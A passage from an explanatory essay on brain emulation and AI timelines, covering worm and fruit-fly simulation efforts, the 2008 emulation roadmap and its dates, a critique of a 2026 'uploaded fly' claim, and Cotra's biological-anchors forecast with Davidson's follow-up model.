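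- **Diffusing molecules.** The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells with no wired connection to the sender. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors.
- **Learning.** A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food. Kaufman noted that it does so without growing new neurons or connections, so something about the existing ones must change. A model with fixed weights cannot learn.

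News reports in 2014 claimed that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind into a robot. Kaufman found that the robot's builder had apparently set every weight to +1 or −1. He proposed a better test, which nobody has passed. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate them. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, that would be real progress towards an upload.

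### The 2021 review and Dalrymple's reply

Ten years after Kaufman's search, another writer repeated it and published the result in *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021). Neither project had produced a simulation that behaved like a worm. Dalrymple had left Nemaload in 2012, and Larson had told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be.

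Dalrymple responded within a week. He said he had been overconfident about how easy the project would be with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. By his account, almost nobody worked towards uploading a worm between 2014 and 2017. He thought the occasional summer student who looked into it for a month made up perhaps 3% to 8% of the world's effort.

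Lack of money was part of the problem. Dalrymple had raised something like $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, but he needed about $1 million. The EU spent several hundred times that amount on the Human Brain Project.

He also thought the project was a bad career move for an academic. It required advances in genetics, optics, computer vision and statistics all at once, while a partly finished system would have given biologists little that they could not measure more easily in other ways. Most funders also want to cure human brain diseases, for which worms are a poor model.

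This explains the slow progress quite well, but it does not show that $1 million would have made the forecast come true. According to a 2025 essay in Asterisk magazine by a researcher who is building a worm simulation, the necessary tools either did not exist in 2013 or were not ready. Researchers normally measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at a time. Much better calcium indicators, proteins that glow when a neuron is active, appeared between 2013 and 2015. Dalrymple would have had to invent several of these tools himself or wait for them.

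### The 2023 atlas

Researchers had meanwhile made progress on recording and stimulating the worm's neurons. The first recording of activity across most of its brain covered about 100 neurons in an animal that could not move, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019). *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans* (Shipley, Clark and colleagues, 2014) described an instrument that could stimulate and record chosen neurons while the worm crawled. But in 2021 Dalrymple still knew of no published experiment that recorded the whole nervous system while stimulating individual cells, a combination he considered essential.

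A team at Princeton came close two years later. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons carried a protein that activates the cell under light, a calcium indicator, and coloured labels that identify each neuron. They held a worm still, activated one neuron for a fraction of a second, recorded how the other neurons in the head responded, and activated another 30 seconds later. A session lasted up to 40 minutes. By combining recordings from 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

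In 1,310 of those pairs (6%), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. About 11% of these effects were inhibitory. Pairs with a direct wired connection were more likely than others to respond, but Randi and colleagues could detect no signal in many of them.

They then tested how well the wiring map could predict the measurements. They built a computer model from the map, using the number of synapses for each connection's strength, gene activity for its sign, and common assumptions about timing. The model's R² score was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. They next fitted the strengths and signs to the data without adding connections, which improved the match, but it remained poor.

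Diffusing molecules called neuropeptides explained part of the gap. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides properly, and the wiring map predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. They also found 53 pairs of neurons in which a signal passed in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely through neuropeptides. Some signals of this type arrived in less than a second, although biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences.

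The atlas largely supports what Dalrymple said in 2011 about the wiring map, but much remains to be measured. The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second instead of 0.15, so their neural signals may differ too. Responses to the same stimulus varied between worms and from one trial to the next. Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time, so they could not see how neurons act in combination. They also pooled data from 113 worms, so the atlas describes an average worm, as White's map did.

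### What worm models can do now

OpenWorm is still running, and according to its page *Randi et al. 2023*, the project has added the atlas to its datasets. The Asterisk essay says that in ten years OpenWorm has made no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, for lack of data.

The most advanced recent model is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates the worm's nervous system, body and environment. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, notes that the simulated worm zigzags towards something attractive, as real worms do. Other groups have left out the body, or most of the neurons, to concentrate on neural activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), for example, models a core set of the neurons that control crawling forwards and backwards.

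| Model | What it reproduces | What it fills in or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2005 | Response to a poke on the head | A learning program invented the connection strengths |
| OpenWorm, since 2011 | Basic crawling | Many cell properties come from other species; the simulated body sends no signals back to the neurons |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | Zigzag movement towards an attractant | The wiring map limits which neurons connect, but cannot supply the connection strengths |
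| Simeon and colleagues, 2024 | Neural activity one time step ahead, learned from recordings of 284 worms | No biological mechanism, body or behaviour |
| Premotor model, 2025 | Activity of neurons that control crawling | Most of the nervous system |

None of these models can be trained to seek a new temperature, as a real worm can, and none copies an individual worm.

Researchers are also still trying new hardware for simulating the worm. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) uses one of Intel's brain-inspired chips. But a more efficient chip helps little when nobody knows what numbers to load into it. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, write that the existing datasets are too small to model the whole worm and come from different animals, which makes it hard to combine data on wiring, molecules and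 activity. They propose measuring all three in the same worm and repeating this for many worms. The Asterisk essay suggests that thousands may be necessary. As of 2025, no published recording covered 90% of the neurons in a worm's body at once.

### From the worm to the human brain

Kaufman concluded in 2011 that emulating a human brain was probably hundreds of years away. When other commenters asked why, he explained his arithmetic. The worm had already taken 25 years and might take another ten. He guessed that it required a hundredth of the discovery and innovation that a human brain would, and that early successes might attract ten times as many people to the work:

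(25 + 10) × 100 / 10 = 350 years

He added that the error bars were very wide. They have to be, because only the 25 years comes from the worm's history and the other numbers are guesses. If a human brain requires ten times as much innovation as a worm, instead of a hundred, the estimate falls to 35 years, and if it requires a thousand times as much, the estimate rises to 3,500.

One commenter compared emulating the worm to the Human Genome Project, which seemed slow for years because most of the work was developing the methods. Once those existed, the sequencing went quickly. Another thought the main difficulty was understanding individual neurons, rather than simulating many of them. In that case, success with much larger brains would come soon after success with the worm, however long the worm took.

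Kaufman answered that methods developed for worms would not carry over to people. A worm is transparent and thin, has few inputs and outputs, and learns very little. He admitted that this was not strong evidence.

Both sides have turned out to be partly right. Mapping did become much cheaper, as the comparison with the genome suggested. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But recording neurons' activity has not scaled in the same way. With current techniques, light penetrates less than a millimetre into brain tissue, so nobody can use the Princeton team's method on an entire mouse brain, let alone a human one.

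The worm may also be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Randi and colleagues point out that drifting molecules are especially well suited to a small animal, and that in a larger brain they might act more slowly or over a smaller share of the tissue. If so, wiring could matter more in mammals, and the worm would be a worse guide to mammalian brains than its simplicity implies.

A more basic problem is that Kaufman counted calendar years instead of the work done. If Dalrymple is right that hardly anyone worked on the problem for much of that time, the delay reflects a lack of interest as well as difficulty. One critic imagined a poorly funded laboratory that promised in 1970 to land a rocket on its tail by 1980 and failed. That failure would have been a poor reason to expect the feat to take centuries, and engineers with a budget of about $60 million managed it in 1993.

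The failure to emulate the worm is much better evidence against short timelines for brain emulation than for very long ones. Forty years after White's map, researchers still cannot emulate an animal with 302 neurons, so anyone who expects a human emulation within ten years has to explain why the larger brain will be easier or why the effort will be far greater. But this doesn't imply any particular date for success, and it has almost no bearing on AGI built without copying a brain.

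## The 2008 roadmap to emulating a human brain, and where the work stands now

Kaufman reached his estimate of 350 years by scaling up from the history of the worm. Three years earlier, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had tried to list everything a human emulation would require. They brought specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to Oxford in May 2007, and the following year they published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report they called a first draft. They worried that a technology existing only in theory would attract "handwaving", so they stated their assumptions and suggested experiments that could prove them wrong.

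### Scanning, translating and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three stages:

1. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images have to show details of around 5 nanometres.
2. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through them, finds the synapses and identifies the types of cell. It also estimates numbers that the images don't show directly, such as the strength of each synapse.
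3. A computer runs the resulting model, using rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. The model also needs a simulated body and something for the body to interact with.

Like Markram, they thought nobody would have to understand the brain as a whole.

The plan works only if the modeller can safely ignore everything below some level of detail, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so a programmer can emulate an old one by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the currents in its transistors. A turbulent fluid does not, because its smallest eddies affect its largest ones. Nobody knew whether the brain had such a level, and Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation might be impossible if it did not.

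### The dates in the roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from broad modules of thought (level 1) to quantum physics (level 11). In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9.

For most levels, the roadmap estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed and the earliest year when $1 million would buy it. It gives two sets of years because ordinary computers and supercomputers were improving at different rates. Computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years on the slower trend and every 3.7 years on the faster one.

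| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Earliest year, slower trend | Earliest year, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each section of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
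| 8 | The states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Moving from level 4 to level 5 takes 10,000 times as much computing power, or four tenfold increases. That adds about 4 × 6.4 ≈ 26 years on the slower trend and 4 × 3.7 ≈ 15 years on the faster one. A project with $1 billion to spend on computers could start 19 or 11 years earlier, respectively.

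Each of these years is when the hardware would become affordable if that level of detail is enough and computers keep improving at the old rate. It is not a prediction of when someone will emulate a human. Even among the three levels that most of the workshop favoured, the dates run from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

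The dates in the faster column seem too early for its stated budget of $1 million. The column starts with Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million, so the dates should be about seven years later. The column was a good forecast of the fastest machine in existence, though. It gives 2019 for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and Frontier passed that speed in 2022. The slower column's dates were too late, since ten home graphics cards from the early 2020s could together perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second for far less than $1 million.

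The hardware for level 4 has existed for several years, but nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They also saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. But they identified the question that turned out to be harder, how much of a neuron's behaviour anyone can infer from an image of it.

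### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn the roadmap into probabilities. In a Monte Carlo model, a program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready:

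T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For the hardware date, the program picked a level of detail, usually close to level 5, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then found the year when that budget would buy enough computing power, using curves that were fitted to past prices and eventually level off. The other two dates rested on the assumption that serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years. Scanning would take about a decade from then, give or take ten years. The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model was much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

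If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50% chance that it does so before 2064. The middle half of the dates runs from 2053 to 2080, and 2.4% fall before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement met in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Brain emulation has to wait for the slowest of three things, which pushes the date back considerably. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be 12.5%. A forecast based on hardware alone leaves out this delay.

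The 2064 median excludes the 20% of scenarios in which computers never became good enough for emulation. If those scenarios count as failures, the date by which emulation has a 50% chance of arriving moves to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. An earlier version of the model, which used different data on computer prices, had a median of 2059, but 51% of its scenarios failed, so its overall chance of emulation never reaches 50%.

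Sandberg warned against reading the failure rates as the odds that emulation is impossible. The rates depend heavily on where the price curves level off, and on the assumption that no project will ever spend more than $1 billion on computing. He described most of the inputs as his own guesses. The model is useful for showing what follows from those guesses, but running it 100,000 times doesn't make them more accurate.

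### Hanson's argument that emulation would come first

The roadmap gave one reason to expect emulation before other kinds of AI. Emulation had a fairly clear goal, and people could measure how far away it was, which they couldn't do for other kinds of AI.

Robin Hanson developed this into an argument that emulation would come before AI designed from scratch, most fully in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Emulation needs fast computers, good scanners and accurate models of brain cells, all of which were improving, while designing a mind from scratch needs an unknown number of insights. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own specialties had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and they typically answered 5% to 10%. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, but he expected emulation within roughly a century.

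This was a reasonable way to use the evidence he had, but it assumed that AI progress would continue at the same pace and that the alternative to copying a mind was designing one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, similarly describes the alternatives as replicating a brain in great detail or developing intelligent algorithms by hand. But engineers built the most capable AI systems by training large networks on examples. Training shares the main attraction of emulation, which is that nobody has to understand how the finished system thinks, and it doesn't require a brain scanner.

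Hanson's claim is technically undecided if neither AGI nor a human emulation exists yet. But AI has advanced far more quickly than his estimate of 200 to 400 years implied, and emulation has not.

### Progress in recording and mapping

Zanichelli and colleagues compared the state of the field in 2025 with the roadmap and found large but unequal improvements in recording living brains, mapping dead ones and running models.

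Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008. With calcium indicators like those in the worm experiments, researchers can film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Recordings now capture roughly 100 times as much information per second as in 2008, taking into account both the number of neurons and the speed of the measurements. But no one has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, including the worm's.

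The gap is much larger for mammals. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), recording every neuron 200 times per second would produce 14 billion measurements per second in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a human. Filming a million neurons 20 times per second gives 20 million measurements per second, which is 700 times fewer than a mouse would require and 860,000 times fewer than a human would.

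Mapping a brain's wiring is easier to scale up than recording its activity, because the mapping is done on a dead brain. A laboratory can slice the brain, image it for years and use as many microscopes as it can afford. Recording requires keeping the brain alive and reasonably undisturbed, so mapping is likely to stay ahead.

For years the most expensive part of mapping was checking the software's work. A program that traces neurons through millions of images sometimes breaks one cell into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find these mistakes. Checking a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checking a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that put this checking at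 $7 billion to $21 billion. Taking the images would cost only $200 million to $300 million.

Three recent developments have made him more hopeful:

- Google's PATHFINDER program, released in 2025, has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible connections. It reduces the human checking by a factor of about 80.
- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a material similar to the absorbent in nappies, making it up to twenty times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then see the synapses, and dyes can show which proteins they contain.
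- The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so a program can recognise pieces of the same cell.

Schons thinks researchers could use these methods to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports a longer estimate of another 10 to 15 years for the mouse, after a fly map that took six years.

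### How far each animal has got

The table combines Zanichelli and colleagues' findings with figures and projections from Schons, who led their project.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Cost of mapping per neuron | Projected emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | The whole adult brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | About $100 | In 3 to 8 years, for about $100 million |
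| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | About $100 | In 3 to 8 years, for about $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, partly checked | About 1 million neurons | About $1,000 for checking alone | 2030s, for about $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Small areas, in patients | Would have to fall to $0.01 for a $1 billion map | Late 2040s, for tens of billions |

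The mouse and human projections depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons calls them optimistic. He thinks costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. A 50-year delay could move the human date from the late 2040s to nearly 2100.

His figures also assume that prices will keep falling. If a mouse map costs about $100 million and a human brain is about a thousand times as large, the first human map would cost around $100 billion at current prices, which is more than the tens of billions he projects for the entire emulation.

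The zebrafish may become the best test of whether a brain's wiring map can be combined with a recording of its activity. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one young fish while it performed tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. This avoids the problem with the worm data, which came from different animals. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

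As with the worm, the main obstacle to emulating a human brain is now missing measurements, not computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate on their website that a model of a human brain needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. That is ten times the speed the roadmap gave for level 4. Schons estimates that this would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would sit idle much of the time while data moved between them.

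### What the fly model predicted

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The same year Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of the whole brain based on such a map.

Each neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It works like the threshold neuron in Kaufman's explanation of the worm, except that the total of its inputs gradually leaks away, so signals have to arrive close together to make it fire. The model sets the strength of each connection by the number of synapses, and its sign by whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others. It leaves out cell shape, the effects of most brain chemicals and any ability to learn.

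Shiu's team stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and watched the activity spread. The model predicted which other neurons would respond and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. The patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Schons points out that most of the simulated brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

This result is better than the one from the worm's wiring map, where a model based on synapse counts did worse than guessing the average. But the worm researchers tried to predict the responses between thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu's team looked at a few strong pathways from the senses to a known action. Success on those pathways shows that wiring carries a lot of information about what a circuit does, but it reveals little about the rest of the fly's brain or about behaviour that depends on what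 a particular fly has learned.

Shiu's model meets most of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation. It probably doesn't meet the one for cell types, because it distinguishes little more than excitatory cells from inhibitory ones.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

On March 8, 2026, Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) described "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how the 91% was measured. A video that reached millions of people showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food beside a display of flickering neurons.

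Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's team chose by hand and turns it into a command, such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body carries out the command, its sensory input changes, and the cycle starts again.

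The brain model therefore doesn't control the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. The body software could already produce walking and grooming movements. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a few simple rules could have replaced the whole brain model and produced much the same video. For example, the rules could make the fly groom if it was dusty, feed if it found sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

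Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a paper that made the same point with an experiment. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to connect a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for using six of them, and the ability to walk must have come from the training. Brunton called the result a caution for anyone interpreting such models, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

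Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, said the experiment suggested that researchers should check whether a randomly connected network could do the same thing. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that without more details from Eon, nobody could tell whether its fly was any more accurate than a random network.

Eon's staff conceded much of this. Andregg acknowledged in the announcement that the fly could not form long-term memories and that Eon had no scan of the body from which to trace the motor neurons. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Some people who want emulation to succeed were also critical. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions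 and tests before anyone makes such claims.

The announcement showed that someone could join a model of a fly's brain to a model of its body and run them together. It was not an emulation of a fly, so it doesn't count as an early success for the three-to-eight-year forecast. Eon has since set a goal that is easier to score, which is to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* called that goal "ambitious". Schons predicts a mouse emulation in the 2030s, assuming a budget of about $1 billion.

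### Current dates for a human emulation

In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that human brain emulation was "likely a few decades away", and that researchers could emulate a zebrafish or a fruit fly in three to eight years. These estimates are not independent of Schons's, because the institute was describing the *State of Brain Emulation* report. Its five authors include Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, and Shiu, who the report discloses owns shares in Eon. The dates may still be right, but they come from a small group of people who work on emulation and mostly want it to happen.

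Independent estimates are hard to find because the field is so small. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Neuroscientists outside that group seem more cautious. Before Eon's announcement, much of the fly research community thought that uploading even a fly was probably decades away, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions. An uploaded fly would have to reproduce everything a particular fly could do, whereas Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many animals' data.

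The predicted dates for emulating a human brain have changed less than the reasons behind them. In 2008 the roadmap's rough conclusion was "before mid-century", Sandberg's median in 2014 was 2064, and the optimistic date in 2026 is the late 2040s. The roadmap's dates came from the price of computers, while Schons's depend mainly on the cost of collecting biological data, which has a much shorter record.

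Schons forecasts a well-tested emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish brain between 2029 and 2034, which will be the first check on his timeline. If nobody has produced one by 2034, his dates for mouse and human emulations would move back too, because he made them conditional on success with the smaller brain.

### Why few AGI forecasts now depend on emulation

Even Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is no earlier than 2047, the median forecast for HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and some forecasters expect AGI within a few years. On those views, brain emulation would affect when AGI arrives only if other AI research stalled for decades.

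Emulation has also lost the advantage that attracted forecasters. In 2008 it seemed to offer a measurable path, while nobody could tell how far away AI was. Researchers can now test AI systems on many kinds of work and follow their progress from month to month. Progress in emulation is harder to measure, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still lacks standard tests of whether an emulation is faithful.

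Schons became interested in emulation largely because he hoped that AI based on human brains would share human values. He is now less sure of that, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on emulation's uses in science and medicine.

AI could shorten the work. PATHFINDER has already removed much of the human checking, which was the largest cost in the 2023 estimate for the mouse. Better programs might also learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape and proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues propose training such programs on small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to brains too large to record, such as the human brain with its 86 billion neurons.

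Schons doubts that AI will speed up everything else as much. Laboratories still have to breed animals, record them while they behave, preserve their brains and image the tissue, and many of these steps must happen in order. If a programme takes 20 years and 12 of them go to physical work that cannot be sped up, an AI that did the rest instantly would still leave 12 years.

More machines and staff could speed up some of the physical work, since a hundred microscopes can image a brain faster than ten, but researchers could still collect the wrong data. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they later found they had missed an important protein, they would have to start again with another brain. They would probably want to test the whole process on several mice before trying it on a human.

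Learning makes this even harder, and Markram's model left that out too. An electron microscope can image a synapse only after the animal is dead, so it cannot show the same synapse before and after the animal learns something. Researchers would have to use other experiments to work out how experience changes each kind of synapse, and then check that the model still behaved correctly after days or weeks.

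An AI that could plan and run most of this research without people would already do much of what the usual definitions of AGI require. AGI would then come first, and the date of a human emulation would depend on the date of AGI rather than the other way round.

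## The 2020 forecast from biological anchors, and why its date moved

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. She used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then worked out when somebody could afford that much. Her forecast did not depend on anyone copying a brain. She circulated a draft of more than 200 pages and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that her estimates were "very much in flux".

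Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. A system could have that impact without doing everything people can do, so transformative AI is not quite AGI, but most people who discuss her dates treat them as dates for AGI.

### How the model produces a date

The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs.
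2. From this and other biological quantities, estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra did this in six ways, which she called anchors, and each gives a range.
3. Weight the six ranges by how plausible they are and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. For each future year, project how much computation the largest project could afford and how much more efficient algorithms will have become.
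5. For each year, add up the probability of every requirement that such a project could meet.

The fourth step gives a quantity called effective computation:

E(t) = a(t) × S(t) / p(t)

Here S(t) is what the project spends in year t, p(t) is the price of one FLOP, and a(t) is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. Suppose a project can pay for 10³⁰ FLOP and algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020. Its effective computation is 10³² FLOP, so it could meet any requirement up to that size. If the model assigns 30% probability to requirements of 10³² FLOP or less, the forecast chance of transformative AI by that year is 30%.

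Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. She assumed that both trends would eventually level off, and that spending would rise until one project cost 1% of a leading economy's annual output.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

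The figure for the brain came from Carlsmith's 2020 report, which gave a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a wide range around it. One of his methods was to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must run at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

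Carlsmith compared this with estimates scaled up from the retina, as Moravec's were, and from artificial neural networks that do part of the visual cortex's work. He also estimated an upper limit from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which means a brain running on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 10²² bits per second. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These estimates assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

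Cotra's central assumption was that a transformative AI would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones.

### The six anchors

The table gives rounded sizes, which leave out much of the spread in Cotra's own distributions.

| Anchor | What training would take | Approximate FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
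| Human lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting up to about 17 minutes | 10²⁹ to 10³² | 15–20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with examples lasting up to about 12 days | 10³² to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with examples lasting up to about 32 years | 10³⁵ to 10³⁸ | 15–20% |
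| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' brains have ever performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that Cotra held back the other 10% in case every anchor was far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest, since it only multiplies Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed by about 32 years. Cotra gave this anchor little weight and allowed for the possibility that machines learn much less efficiently than children.

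The three network anchors share 65% of the weight, according to the AI safety centre CeSIA. They start from the finding that larger networks need more examples. A network as large as a brain would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and would need about 10¹³ examples. The "horizon" is how long the network has to work on one example before it finds out how well it did. If each second of work takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, a horizon of H seconds requires

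10¹³ × H × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁹ × H FLOP.

Guessing the next word of a text takes about a second, so the total is 10²⁹. If each example is a day's work (about 10⁵ seconds), the total is 10³⁴. Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative AI would need, and the choice can change the total by a factor of up to a billion.

The genome anchor is based on a loose analogy between training and evolution. The human genome holds less than a billion bytes, so the network would be small, but each trial would be long because natural selection acts on a genome over a whole life.

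For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them about as simple as nematode worms, with brains performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or a few hundred million years, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives the same total. One objection is that this estimate counts only the animals' neurons. If engineers also had to simulate the animals' environment, the total could be many orders of magnitude higher.

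### The result

The model's estimated chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra also used the same model to produce a conservative forecast, with a median of 2090, and an aggressive one, with a median of 2040. She wrote that the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when a shortage of data or testing could hold a project back. She also thought it probably underestimated the chance in the distant future, because somebody might have found a completely different method by then.

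An early reader compared Cotra's model to climate models. He argued that people who disagreed with her should put their own numbers into it instead of averaging her date with others. He did this himself and expected a much lower compute requirement.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. He took most of his estimate of the training requirement from her but added a feedback loop. Before AI can do all human work, it can do some of it, including some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up.

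His best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective computation as training one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In the median run, developers achieved that increase in three years. The feedback brought the date forward by about a decade, to the early 2040s.

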